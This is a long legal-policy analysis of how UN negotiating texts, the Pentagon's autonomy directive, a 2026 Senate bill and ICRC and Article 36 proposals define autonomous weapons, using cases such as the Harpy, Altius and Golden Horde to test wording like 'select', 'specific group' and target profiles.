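A definition that joins three verbs with "and" covers only weapons that do all three things, while one that uses "or" covers weapons that do any of them. Adding a verb therefore narrows the first definition and widens the second. This difference is easy to miss in a long negotiation. In 2025, delegations that wanted "and" cited the 2019 text in support, although that text uses "or".

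The chair dropped "identify" in May 2025, reasoning that a machine normally has to identify something before it can select it, so "select" already covers both. Supporters of the shorter text thought it left fewer loopholes. Suppose a reconnaissance drone finds and classifies three howitzers, and a munition then picks one of them and attacks. With "identify" in the text, the maker could argue that the munition selects and engages but never identifies. Opponents replied that identification and selection are separate phases of targeting, and that merging them would blur the boundary with weapons the group was not meant to cover.

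The ICRC had treated identification as part of selection ten years earlier, but it now proposed restoring the verb "identify" and defining it as scanning the surroundings and matching a person or object against a preset target profile. The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), restored the verb without the definition, so it could still have any of the meanings that Sari found in the talks. The meaning matters because the text now covers only weapons that identify targets. A Harpy identifies radars if the verb means only matching an object to a profile, but if it also includes building the profile, no weapon in service identifies anything and the text covers none of them.

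### The quarrel over fire-and-forget missiles

The same December draft dealt with that danger in a new subparagraph A, under which a system stays within the characterization even if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". A munition will still count as autonomous if people decide that it will look for howitzers, supply the pictures and set the threshold.

The December wording solved one problem but created another, because it did not distinguish a Javelin gunner's frame around one tank from a programmer's description of all tanks. Both give the missile something to match. At the March 2026 session, some delegations warned that the clause could extend to fire-and-forget and homing missiles, which armies can use in compliance with the law of war.

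To remedy this, a sentence added on 5 March excluded systems when the attackers choose the specific targets. By June 2026, the exclusion applied when the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets" that the system will engage. This wording expresses the rule that a person selects the target and a machine tracks it.

Sari explains the exclusion using the case of a unique target at a known location. In that case, the crew have finished selecting before they launch the weapon, which only has to deliver the explosive, even if a sensor makes it more accurate. This explanation is convincing for a bridge but less so for a lorry in a moving column, which the weapon has to tell apart from the other vehicles when it arrives. The June wording did not require a known location.

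At the last session, which began on 31 August, several states proposed that for the exclusion to apply, the attackers must determine the target and also determine, or at least consider, the moment, timing or circumstances of the engagement. Israel objected to adding the moment of engagement, according to the automatic transcript of the 1 September debate (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). It argued that what matters is who determines the target, and that once people have done so, they have made the critical judgement.

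### What paragraph 25 covers

The main sentence of the adopted paragraph describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention from its human operator, and of causing loss of life in doing so.

"Operating together" replaced "functionally integrated", which had suggested that a component belonged to the system only if the weapon needed it. EJIL: Talk! gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the older wording excluded the station. The chair told delegates that the new phrase means the same and is easier to understand. EJIL: Talk! questions this, because engineers integrate components on purpose, while sensors, software and weapons can operate together much more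 loosely. Read literally, the phrase could make a surveillance sensor part of a weapon because it can send data to a targeting system, and states might then have to review the sensor's legality as they would a weapon's.

Earlier versions also used other words in place of "capable of". The June draft covered components that "can" identify, select and engage. At the start of the last session, the chair proposed components that operate together "to" do these things. Israel preferred "to", which it thought tied the components more clearly to the functions that characterise the system. Germany, Japan, Norway, Canada, Belgium and others supported a British proposal to bring back "can". The difference matters because "to" can express a purpose. A manufacturer could say that it had assembled the parts to help an operator and not to select targets, whatever else the parts could do together.

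The adopted wording classifies systems by what they can do. On the last day, before the adoption, the chair read out a statement of how the group understood the text, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He said delegations had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function. A maker therefore cannot exempt a drone from the paragraph by calling it a reconnaissance aid or by pointing out that crews rarely use its autonomous mode.

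The same reasoning limits the effect of the phrase about loss of life. Belgium and Denmark had worried that a reference to lethal force would exclude some autonomous weapons. The chair explained that the capability test also applies to how a weapon engages its target. A drone that can kill still falls under the characterization even if its crew send it against an empty radar vehicle.

He also explained how the two sentences of subparagraph A fit together. If people name a class of targets and the system works out which members to attack, the system still falls under the definition. If the attackers have themselves determined a specific group, such as one particular formation, the exclusion can apply.

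The statement helps to interpret the paragraph but is not part of it. The paragraph is only a working characterization, and Turkey put on record that it regards the wording as descriptive and open to later change. Other states were unhappy for the opposite reason, and at a preparatory meeting the following week Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced late changes to the report, some of them fundamental (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). ICRC (2026) had called the July draft of paragraph 25 workable and urged states not to narrow it.

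The convention's Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a decision to "elaborate" an instrument on these weapons and to have government experts report back in 2028. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument and that Russia had blocked formal negotiations all week.

### The Altius as a test

Anduril's Altius could reportedly carry out a mission by itself, but it waits for an operator's approval. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", meaning that a person supervises and can step in. Just Security points out that the Pentagon calls such weapons operator-supervised autonomous systems. However, the approval step makes the Altius semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's terms.

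Paragraph 25 gives a less certain result because its main sentence concerns what the drone can do, while the exclusion in subparagraph A, at least in its June wording, concerns the attack. If the description is right, the Altius can identify, select and engage a target without a person, so the main sentence covers it even if an operator presses a button every time. But an operator who studies the video and approves one howitzer has arguably determined the specific target, so the exclusion seems to apply.

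One way to reconcile them is to apply the exclusion attack by attack. The characterization would not cover the Altius on Monday, when an operator picks the howitzer, but would cover it on Tuesday, when the crew lets it search alone. This fits the reference to the people who plan, decide upon or carry out "the attack". But some of the proposed duties, such as legal review and testing, come long before any attack, when nobody knows how a crew will use the drone.

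A stricter reading would include every system capable of selecting targets, however its crew uses it, and exclude only weapons that can do no more than pursue a target somebody has given them. That fits the chair's emphasis on capability. But the main sentence already leaves out weapons that cannot select targets, so the exclusion would be almost redundant. It would also not cover the homing missiles that prompted it, since an Exocet released toward an empty patch of sea will attack whatever ship turns up. The attack-by-attack reading therefore seems better, although it makes the definition depend partly on use, while the chair described it in terms of capability.

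Even then, it is unclear whether approving a machine's proposal amounts to determining the target. There is a good case that an operator who compares six boxes on a screen and picks one has determined the target. The case is much weaker if the operator sees only one box and has two seconds to answer yes or no. The chair spoke of groups that the personnel had determined themselves, which suggests that determining a target takes more than approving it, but he was explaining the word "group", not the confirmation of a single target.

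"Capable" also leaves unclear how much change to the drone one may assume. Suppose Anduril delivered an Altius whose software would not release the weapon without an operator's command. The drone could not engage alone as delivered, but it might after a software update. If possible updates count, nearly every armed drone with a camera and a decent computer is capable. If only the current settings count, an army can take a drone out of the characterization by switching off a mode, then switch the mode back on on the way to the front. Judging the drone by what its installed software can do under any of its settings would avoid both results, but the main sentence of paragraph 25 does not mention software or settings.

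### "Or" in the Senate bill

U.S. Senator Adam Schiff introduced S.4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, three days after the presidential memorandum. Much of the bill follows the Pentagon's vocabulary, but it calls a weapon system autonomous if, after activation, the system "can identify, select, or engage targets" without a human operator intervening or communicating with it.

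Taken literally, "or" means that any one of these abilities is enough to make a weapon autonomous. A Javelin would qualify because it engages its target after launch without further help from the gunner. So would a drone that follows a lorry its pilot has marked. The added words about communication fit that drone especially well, because its makers built it to continue without a link to the pilot.

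The rest of the bill supports a narrower reading of the "or". The next sentence includes human-supervised weapons that "can select and engage" targets without further input, with "and" instead of "or". The bill also keeps a semi-autonomous category for weapons intended to engage only targets that an operator has previously selected, and allows these to acquire, track and identify potential targets autonomously. That category would be pointless if every weapon that can identify or engage were autonomous, so a court or a Pentagon lawyer would probably read the "or" narrowly. But the definitions do not state that the categories exclude each other, and one of the permitted functions is strangely worded as terminal guidance "on how to narrowly categorize selected targets". Terminal guidance normally means steering a weapon onto its target, which has little to do with categorising.

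Applied to the same weapons, the texts give these results:

| Weapon and use | Directive 3000.09 | Paragraph 25 | S.4697 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy searching for any matching radar | Autonomous | Inside | Autonomous |
| Javelin, or a drone with only a tracker, following one marked vehicle | Semi-autonomous | Outside | Semi-autonomous, but also autonomous if "or" is literal |
| Altius with an operator approving each target, as reported | Semi-autonomous as used, though it also meets "can" | Capable, but arguably outside for that attack | Fits both definitions |

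Under the bill, the label matters less than the table suggests, because the main requirements apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets. With some exceptions, such systems would need approval before development and again before fielding, and three senior officials would carry out the first review. The bill would end the directive's exemption from senior review for many semi-autonomous weapons, very likely including a drone that uses a neural network to follow a vehicle the pilot has marked. An older tracker that uses a correlation filter for the same job might fall outside the requirements, depending on how broadly officials read the bill's definition of AI, which comes from a 2020 law.

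The bill also extends the Pentagon's old rule on lost communications to cover autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms as well as semi-autonomous ones. It adds "general classes or specific types of targets" to what a drone may not select and engage unless an operator has previously selected them. This addition can be read as loosening the rule, although it appears to tighten it. If an operator selected the class "howitzers" before the link failed, the drone may arguably attack any howitzer it finds. On the stricter reading, the operator must have selected that particular howitzer or its group. The choice of reading would determine whether a jammed drone may keep searching for a target or must give up.

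## Target profiles as another way to draw the line

The definitions compared so far depend on who or what chose the target, and diplomats have spent years arguing over verbs such as "select". Another approach classifies weapons by what triggers the strike. Under this approach, a weapon belongs in the restricted group if it strikes when sensor data match a stored description of a type of target (a target profile), whether or not anyone would call this "selecting".

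Richard Moyes developed this approach in a 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. He separates weapons that apply force to a "where and when" from those that apply it to a "what". A gunner who fires an ordinary artillery shell chooses where and when it should land, because the target is there. Someone who lays a mine chooses only what sort of thing should set it off.

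### From a spring to a radar signature

Article 36 uses "target profile" to mean the set of conditions under which a weapon applies force, at least some of which its sensors must detect. The profile can be an acoustic signature in a torpedo or a radar signature in a missile-defence gun. It can also be pressure on a spring, as in a typical anti-personnel mine, which explodes when something presses on it with a weight of more than 10 kilograms. The mine has a target profile, but Sari would not normally say that it selects a target, because it doesn't compare alternatives.

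A target profile only approximates the targets its designer intended. Anti-vehicle mines often need a pressure of about 150 kilograms, which ought to let a person walk over them safely, but Article 36 cites research from Loughborough University showing that a skipping child can easily exceed that. A mine set off this way would be working as designed. Similarly, a commander may use a weapon that homes in on engine heat to hit armoured vehicles, but civilian cars have hot engines too. Article 36 therefore wants commanders to know everything that would match a profile, including things they do not want to hit. It also suggests banning profiles that represent people and profiles that change while the weapon is in use.

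The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses the same idea in its definition. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to one or more targets "without human intervention". The paper explains that after a person activates the weapon, information from its sensors triggers the strike on the basis of a "generalized" target profile, such as the shape, infrared signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The person therefore cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

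This definition covers mines and close-in guns such as Phalanx, but not weapons that are autonomous only in other functions, such as navigation or "locking on" to pre-defined targets.

### A stored picture of one truck

Suppose a drone pilot marks a grey truck and the video link then fails. The tracker keeps a small picture of the truck, compares it with each new frame and steers the drone toward the best match until it hits. The machine has matched sensor data to a stored pattern and applied force as a result. Article 36 says a target profile can be considered "a pattern of sensor data that is taken to represent a target", and the picture of the truck fits that description.

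An endnote nevertheless puts such weapons in a separate category, for weapons whose operator has identified the specific object to attack, "or at least a specific sensor-representation of that object", for example by picking out one radar signal. The operator has specified the sensor input that the weapon will pursue, but not the time and place of the impact.

There are good reasons for this exception. Unlike the signals in the Harpy's library, the picture shows a truck that the pilot has looked at. The pilot also knows what the drone is supposed to hit, which removes most of the uncertainty that worries the ICRC. Without the exception, the proposed ban on changing profiles would oddly prohibit the Javelin, which keeps updating its stored picture in flight, but allow a Harpy with a fixed library.

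The case for the exception gets weaker if the tracker loses the truck. Suppose the truck passes under a bridge, and ten seconds later the drone's camera shows three grey trucks on the other side. The tracker now has to identify the truck by appearance, and if all three match its stored picture, that picture describes little more than a type. Some re-acquisition rules are even looser and accept anything that a detector labels "truck". The strike then depends on a generalized profile, even though a pilot marked the original truck.

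One way to separate these cases is to ask what the drone would do if the marked truck drove away unseen. If it would hit a similar truck instead, appearance alone can trigger the strike, and the picture serves as a target profile. If it would report the loss and break off, the pilot's mark still determines what it may hit. A drone could fail this test through poor tracking alone, since many trackers in the 2024 competition almost never noticed that their target had gone. Manufacturers might find that harsh, but a pilot who knew how such a tracker behaved could not be confident that the drone would hit only the marked truck.

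The word "generalized" leaves some cases open. Article 36 treats a weapon programmed to recognise the sounds of individual enemy ships as having a very precise profile. Under the ICRC's wording, one could argue that a recording of a single ship is not generalized and that the ship is a pre-defined target. The Ukrainian test in which one drone photographed a car for another to find raises the same difficulty. People had chosen that car and supplied a representation of it, so Article 36's exception seems to apply, even though the pictures would also match any similar car.

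### The duty to verify

The difference between one object and a type also matters in the law of war. The duty to check that a target is a military objective, as far as that is feasible, comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It falls on the people who plan an attack or decide to launch it. Sari, a professor of international law, divides this duty into four tasks:

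- gathering information about the target
- assessing how reliable the information is
- deciding whether the target is one that the law allows them to attack
- confirming that the object about to be hit is the one they assessed, which he calls individuation

Because of the last task, Sari says the duty concerns a particular object, not a class. The treaty refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and the Red Cross's 1958 draft rules required attackers to ensure these were "duly identified". Sari also cites the war crimes case against Dragomir Milošević, in which the appeal judges refused to treat attacks as lawful just because of the character of the zones where they took place, and held that an attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants case by case.

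A person can complete all four tasks before launch if a pilot watches soldiers load shells onto a truck and then marks the truck, but not if a crew sends a munition to search for trucks. Sari explains in an August 2026 article for the Lieber Institute that the crew can settle the legal status of the type, approve the profile and set the confidence required for a match. The weapon then has to gather information in flight, assess the match and individuate the truck. The crew also cannot finish weighing the expected civilian harm against the military advantage before launch, because both depend on which truck the weapon finds and what is next to it.

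This contrast slightly oversimplifies designated tracking. Sari himself says that the duty continues until the attack, and that in fast-moving operations, tracking keeps the identification valid until the strike. He notes that Norway's military manual requires attackers to re-identify a person they have lost from sight. If the same reasoning applies to a truck, a drone that loses its target and finds it again without the pilot is doing part of the verification, so the pilot has finished that work before launch only if the tracker never loses the truck.

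### Who has to judge, and when

The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but insists that people must decide whether an attack is lawful. With an autonomous weapon, nobody intervenes between activation and the strike, so people must make that judgement before they activate it. The ICRC treats every strike as an attack that begins at activation. The user must be satisfied that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active.

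This is easier for some targets than others. The ICRC points out that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon designed to detect the signature of a type of enemy submarine. But a weapon designed to detect utility trucks taken over by soldiers could easily hit similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. The ICRC would therefore allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

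Sari's Lieber Institute article raises three objections. First, matching a truck to a profile at a required level of confidence is already part of verifying it, so the technical tasks cannot be cleanly separated from the legal ones. Second, there is no particular truck to verify at activation. Third, the ICRC says attackers must keep gathering information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. If the attack begins at activation, Sari says, the machine must do this while it searches. He argues that a strict ban on delegating legal judgements would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC itself does not draw.

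The ICRC has a partial answer to the point about activation. If a commander knows that the only vehicles in a stretch of desert are enemy tanks, they have already checked that any tank the weapon hits is a lawful target. But a commander who knows this much has come close to selecting the tanks as a group, so the ICRC's conditions mostly permit weapons whose targets people have nearly chosen already.

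The ICRC wants people to supervise these weapons and be able to stop them, so a person could do some of the checking during the attack. This requires a working radio link, so Sari's objection is strongest for weapons built to operate without one.

Suppose that in the invented district with 10 howitzers among 1,000 objects, the other 990 are civilian. At its high threshold, the recognizer reported an average of eight howitzers and one civilian object. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes, so it would rule out launching a weapon that acts on these reports.

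On Sari's approach, the answer depends on how certain an attacker must be, and countries set different standards. According to Sari, Norway's manual requires a target to be more likely than not lawful. These recognizer reports would meet that standard, since 89 percent of them are correct. They may not meet the "reasonable certainty" that France and Spain ask for, since one in nine is wrong. At the middle threshold, only 49 percent of the reports were correct, which would fail even Norway's standard. Sari favours a standard that varies with the military advantage and the harm that a mistake would cause.

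Sari also accepts that people must verify a target themselves if they can feasibly do it better than the machine, other things being equal. But he would let a capable machine do all of the verification if human checks would slow the attack so much that its military advantage nearly disappeared, provided that the benefit outweighed the likely harm to civilians. The ICRC persuasively replies that an attacker cannot skip a feasible precaution just because the chosen weapon is too fast for it, and may have to use a slower weapon instead.

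A weapon could also break off an attack whenever it detected possible harm to civilians. Sari thinks this would require the least from the technology, though it would make the weapon much less useful. Article 36 warns against relying on such a feature. The law presumes that objects are civilian unless there is evidence that they are not. A weapon that spares only what it recognises as civilian puts the burden on civilians to be recognisable, and an ambulance's markings may be invisible to the camera.

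Sari explains verification better, since a weapon that finds its own target does part of the verifying, whatever one calls it. But his approach requires users to know how often the recognizer is wrong in the place where they will use it, and manufacturers rarely publish such error rates. Without them, the ICRC's strict conditions are a safer basis for deciding whether to launch. The two positions are also closer than they first appear. In the Lieber Institute article, Sari would let a machine take over a verification task only if its operator can anticipate how it will perform, and the ICRC wants to prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand and predict.

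### What becomes easier to check

A profile has to exist in the weapon before the weapon can use it, so an inspector can look for it. A tester can press on a mine or show a seeker different vehicles and record what triggers it, without asking what anyone intended. Article 36 points out that negotiators have already dealt with profiles in this way. In talks on landmines, they discussed anti-vehicle mines with fuzes so sensitive that a person might set them off. More recently, investigators could tell from the code of Russian Molniya drones which kinds of object the software had been trained to attack, without access to the crew's orders.

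Profiles that a neural network has learned are much harder to check than a spring. Article 36 warns that the things that wrongly trigger such a network may look nothing like the target to a person. A tester could show it a hundred kinds of truck and still not discover that a garden shed triggers it too.

Finding a profile also does not show how the weapon uses it. The network in the TFL-1 module recognises tanks to help the drone stay on the one its pilot marked. Anduril's Altius recognises targets and then waits for approval. An inspector who found a list of target classes in either would still need to know whether a person had to choose the object before the weapon could strike it. The ICRC's exemption for pre-defined targets and the exclusion in subparagraph 1A of the UN group's June 2026 draft both depend on whether people had already decided what the weapon would attack.

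## When a person designates a group and the machine divides it

A commander who orders a strike on a column of tanks has decided what the weapons may attack, but not which weapon hits which tank. If there are fewer weapons than tanks, the commander also hasn't decided which tanks will be hit. A person has still selected the target under both the Pentagon's directive and the exclusion in paragraph 25, if the column counts as a specific group.

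### What counts as a specific target group

The Department of Defense gives three examples of a specific target group, or "discrete group of potential targets": a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of enemy tanks or flotilla of enemy vessels. The enemy has organised each of these groups, so an officer can point to one without describing its members. "Every T-72 in the province" does not qualify, because only the description makes those tanks a group.

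The definition sets no limit on how large or spread out a group may be and does not require the operator to have looked at each member. It also fits awkwardly with the directive's definition of target selection as the identification of "an individual target or a specific group of targets" for engagement. An operator who picks a formation has therefore selected a target, but a weapon that then picks the third tank from the front has identified an individual target, which also sounds like selection.

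The entry on semi-autonomous weapons probably settles the matter. It allows a weapon to prioritise selected targets and time its own firing, as long as an operator controls the selection of targets and groups. On that reading, an operator who chooses the formation selects all its members, and the weapons only rank them.

### Two munitions and three tanks

Mathematicians call this kind of division an assignment problem. The same textbook exercise covers matching taxis to passengers. Suppose a commander designates three tanks and sends two munitions. Software gives each pairing a score, which might be higher if the munition is closer or has a clearer view:

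| | Tank A | Tank B | Tank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munition 1 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Munition 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |

Each munition takes one tank, and they may not both take the same one. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the score of munition *i* against tank *j*, and *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 when the software makes that pairing and 0 when it does not, the software looks for the allocation with the largest total:

Σ *s*ᵢⱼ · *x*ᵢⱼ

There are six possible allocations. The best one sends munition 1 to tank B and munition 2 to tank A, for a total of 16, and tank C escapes. If munition 1 were instead assigned first, to its highest-scoring tank, it would go to tank A and munition 2 would go to tank C, for a total of 14, and tank B would escape. Assigning the munitions this way changes which tank escapes, even though the group and the scores are the same.

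No person decided to spare tank C. People wrote the rules for scoring and matching, perhaps years earlier, but they could not have known which tank would escape, because the scores depend on where everything is during the attack. Reviewing the options would not be practical for a larger group, since six munitions and ten tanks allow 151,200 allocations.

The software has alternatives, criteria and a preference, so it selects in Sari's sense. Its choice may not matter much if a person has verified that all three are enemy tanks, because every allocation then leads to strikes on targets that a person approved. The choice matters more when the tanks differ in ways the scores don't include. If tank B is parked beside a clinic, the likely harm to civilians depends on whether the software sends a munition there. The commander could remove tank B from the group, or approve the attack only if every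 possible allocation would be acceptable.

### Golden Horde

The US Air Force tried this kind of division with real bombs in a program called Golden Horde. Engineers fitted Small Diameter Bombs, which glide to their targets, with radios, a processor and a seeker that homes in on satellite-navigation jammers. According to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, an F-16 released two of the bombs in the first test, on 15 December 2020, and they made contact with each other and detected a jammer. A mission planner had loaded a set of constraints, which the program called rules of engagement. Under these rules, the jammer was not the top priority, and the bombs identified the two highest-priority targets.

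Neither bomb hit its chosen target. Because of an error in loading the software, the new guidance commands never reached the navigation system, and both bombs hit a fail-safe location instead. Scott called the test a partial success in *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration*. The test provides little evidence of how accurately the bombs could strike their chosen targets, but it does show the value of a fallback. When the allocation failed, the bombs went to a location in their existing instructions rather than looking for another target.

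According to AFRL (2021), engineers had fixed the software problem and checked the repair in simulations before the second test, on 19 February 2021. In that test, four bombs identified a "pop-up target", assigned themselves to several targets and struck them at coordinated times. The third test, on 25 May 2021, used six bombs from two aircraft. AFRL (2021) reports that a ground station sent the bombs a new high-priority target while they were in flight. Two bombs made a coordinated attack on a single location, and two others attacked separate targets. The program then moved to a simulated test environment called the Colosseum. The laboratory had said after the first test that it did not plan to put the technology into service on this bomb.

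These tests are good evidence that bombs can share data and divide targets among themselves on a test range, but weaker evidence of how well they would choose targets in combat. All the details come from the laboratory, which published no miss distances and reported no test of whether the bombs could tell a military vehicle from a civilian one.

The laboratory called the weapons semi-autonomous because they "abide by pre-defined Rules of Engagement" and carry out only approved "plays", which are behaviours that the bombs may switch on or off when certain conditions hold. But following preset rules does not make a weapon semi-autonomous under the directive. A Harpy also follows rules that people loaded before launch, yet it selects its own targets.

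Golden Horde may have qualified as semi-autonomous if the planner had loaded a list of known targets and the bombs chose only from that list. The pop-up target is harder to classify this way, because if it was new to the planner as well as to the bombs, no operator had selected it, individually or as part of a group. The third test is easier to defend as semi-autonomous, at least if a person chose the target that the ground station sent. The laboratory had less guidance than it would have today, because the Pentagon did not define "specific target group" until 2023.

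### A formation that has scattered

Designating a group gets harder when the group changes before the weapons arrive. Noah Tan, writing for Just Security in July 2026, imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to seek cover. Tan asks whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. He thinks this would arguably break the link to the original human judgement. He also finds it unclear whether the commander who approved the attack would be responsible for any resulting violation of the law of war.

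There is a reasonable case for letting the drones continue. Tank crews scatter because they expect an attack, and if scattering cancelled the designation, any formation could escape by breaking up. A commander who wanted to destroy ten tanks on the road presumably still wants to destroy them after they scatter into the trees.

But the swarm must be able to identify those tanks. If a reconnaissance drone kept each one in view and passed on its position, the commander's choice would still determine the targets. Without such tracking, the swarm can't distinguish the designated tanks from any others in the wood. Suppose the formation had ten tanks, four tanks from another unit were already in the wood, and the swarm can make ten strikes. There are 1,001 ways to choose ten tanks from fourteen, and only one matches the commander's group. If the software chose without regard to unit, about three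 of the ten strikes would, on average, hit tanks nobody had designated.

The software could leave out any of the three tanks and still attack only what the commander had chosen, but in this case, whether it follows the commander's choice at all depends on which four it leaves out.

Tan infers from the directive's repeated use of "particular" that "any armored vehicle" would probably be too broad to count as a group, and the glossary explicitly rules it out. A swarm that accepts any tank it finds in the wood is selecting by class, even if the commander has limited the search to a small area. Under the version of the directive that Scharre annotated, a weapon that cannot keep to the commander's limits on time and area must end the attack or get further input from an operator. A missing formation seems a good reason to ask the operator, but drones that have lost their link cannot do so and would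 have to break off the attack.

### The order of two words

At the UN talks, the same problem led to an argument over where to put the word "specific". In August, the chair proposed changing "specific target or group of targets" in the June exclusion to "specific target or specific group of targets". He regarded the change as stylistic, according to the United Nations (2026) automatic transcript of the morning debate on 31 August.

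The Red Cross welcomed the word "specific" but wanted it moved so that the phrase would read "group of specific targets". It argued that the law allows attacks only on specific military objectives, so each objective must be specific even when several are physically together. Otherwise, someone might read "group" as a category, such as tanks in general. A weapon would then fall outside the characterization because a person had chosen the category, even though the machine chose the individual tank.

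Pakistan's delegate said that, in practice, soldiers determine groups by their characteristics. If a group defined that way counted as specific, the exclusion would undo the rule that a system still falls within the characterization when people set only the characteristics of its targets. Switzerland gave the example of all tanks in a populated area over a long period. Pakistan preferred to drop "group" and return to the March wording, "the specific target or targets".

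In the United Nations (2026) transcript, Bangladesh's delegate argues for the Red Cross's wording. The delegate says a "specific group of targets" could let a system pick individual targets within a broader category, whereas a "group of specific targets" means that a human has determined each one.

The chair replied that this was why he had not written it. If every member has to be an individual target, the word "group" adds nothing, and the text could read "specific target or targets". Japan and South Korea also thought the Red Cross's word order made a word redundant. Mexico drew the opposite conclusion to the chair's and proposed deleting "group".

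The chair was right about the drafting, but the disagreement was also about substance. Unlike the version Bangladesh supported, his lets people choose a formation without choosing each tank in it.

Norway at first sided with the Red Cross, but after long talks it returned the next day with a narrow reading of the chair's words that it could accept. In the United Nations (2026) transcript for 1 September, Norway says the exclusion covers one highly individualised target, such as a vehicle with a known licence plate, or one highly individualised group, such as "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road". The members of such a group share an identity because they are together in space and time, although nobody has singled them out individually. The exclusion does not apply if the operator instead picks enemy combatants A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield.

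The two readings give opposite results for the first two cases below. "Covered" means that paragraph 25 would apply to a weapon that can identify, select and engage its targets without a person:

| What the attackers have determined | "Group of specific targets" | Norway's reading of "specific group of targets" | Pentagon directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One convoy on one road, with no vehicle singled out | Covered | Excluded | Semi-autonomous |
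| Combatants A, B and C, each chosen by a person, in different places | Excluded | Covered | Semi-autonomous |
| All tanks in a district | Covered | Covered | Autonomous |

Norway's treatment of A, B and C is odd, because a person has made a more detailed choice there than with the convoy. Treating the case as three attacks, each with a single specific target, would avoid this. Norway's treatment of the convoy has a more practical weakness. If the vehicles are a group because they are together on the road, a bus caught in the column might seem to belong to the group. Requiring a person to determine each vehicle would guard against that, but it would bring many attacks on formations back under paragraph 25.

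The understanding that the chair read out on the last day falls between the two positions. According to the United Nations transcript, it defines a specific group as one that the attackers "have themselves determined", not a class within which the system chooses. This meets the Red Cross's main objection because it rules out "tanks in general" as a specific group. But it leaves out Bangladesh's proposed requirement that someone single out each member, and Norway's condition that the members be close together.

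The wording could still cause trouble for Americans who use both texts. The Pentagon classifies a weapon that attacks only a selected group of "potential targets" as semi-autonomous, but under the UN paragraph, determining "a set of potential targets" leaves a system inside the characterization. Israel had warned on 31 August that this phrase was too close to the wording of the exclusion, and would have preferred to mention only the characteristics of potential targets.

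### Where a group becomes a class

A group and a class can contain the same objects. At noon, "the formation on the north road" and "all tanks within a kilometre of the crossroads" might both refer to the same ten tanks. If an eleventh tank arrives, software following the formation should ignore it, but software applying the description should add it. If one of the original ten drives two kilometres away, it still belongs to the formation but no longer fits the description.

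Pakistan was therefore right that people pick out groups by their characteristics, but this does not make every group a class. An officer can recognise a formation by its shape and by the number and type of its vehicles, and the weapons can then track those vehicles. The group becomes a class when the weapons use the same characteristics to decide what else they may attack.

A drone can shift from following a designated group to selecting targets by class during a flight, without anyone changing the order or the software. As long as a column of tanks stays together and in view, the drone can follow it as a whole, even if it cannot tell one tank from another. Once the tanks scatter and the drone loses them, it may have only their type and the search area to guide it. If it keeps attacking on that basis, it has started to select by class, even though the commander designated a particular formation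 and the mission record would show that designation.

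## How time and distance weaken a human designation

Every designation becomes less reliable with time, even when a person has marked a single lorry rather than a whole formation. The person chooses the lorry because of what they see or know at that moment. If the weapon arrives ten seconds later, little will have changed. After an hour, the situation that justified the attack may no longer exist, even though the mission record still lists the target as chosen by a person.

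### What can change after the mark

Suppose a reconnaissance crew watch soldiers load shells onto a green lorry at the edge of a village. An officer designates the lorry as a target, and a munition is launched from 40 kilometres away. Before the munition arrives, villagers may gather around the lorry, or it may drive off, and another green lorry may then park in the same spot. The soldiers may also unload the shells and return the lorry to the farmer who owns it. It would then probably no longer be a lawful target, though it would look the same.

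If the lorry moves or other lorries look like it, it becomes harder to be sure which one the officer meant. Even when that is clear, the presence of bystanders or a new driver raises doubt about whether anyone should still attack it.

A weapon can still find the right bridge a month after a person selects it, but the traffic on the bridge changes by the minute. On 12 April 1999, a NATO aircrew attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia with a weapon that they steered from miles away. A passenger train came onto the bridge while the weapon was in flight, and at least ten people died. Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, told reporters that the airman guiding the weapon saw the train with less than a second to go. The airman was aiming at the bridge and watching it on a screen, but the weapon struck the train. The train's arrival had made his view of what the attack would do out of date.

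### How quickly look-alikes add up

A simple model gives a feel for how fast doubt about identity grows. Suppose nobody observes the lorry for *t* seconds, and its top speed is *v*. It must then be somewhere in a circle of radius *vt* around the place where someone last saw it. If there are *d* similar lorries per square kilometre, the expected number of look-alikes in the circle is:

*N* = *d* × π(*vt*)²

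The table uses a top speed of 10 metres a second and one look-alike per square kilometre. The last column assumes that the weapon searches the whole circle and picks at random among the matching lorries, so its chance of picking the right one is (1 − e⁻ᴺ) / *N*.

| Time unobserved | Radius of the circle | Expected look-alikes | Chance that a random pick is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 50 m | 0.008 | 99.6% |
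| 20 seconds | 200 m | 0.13 | 94% |
| 1 minute | 600 m | 1.1 | 60% |
| 5 minutes | 3 km | 28 | 4% |
| 20 minutes | 12 km | about 450 | 0.2% |

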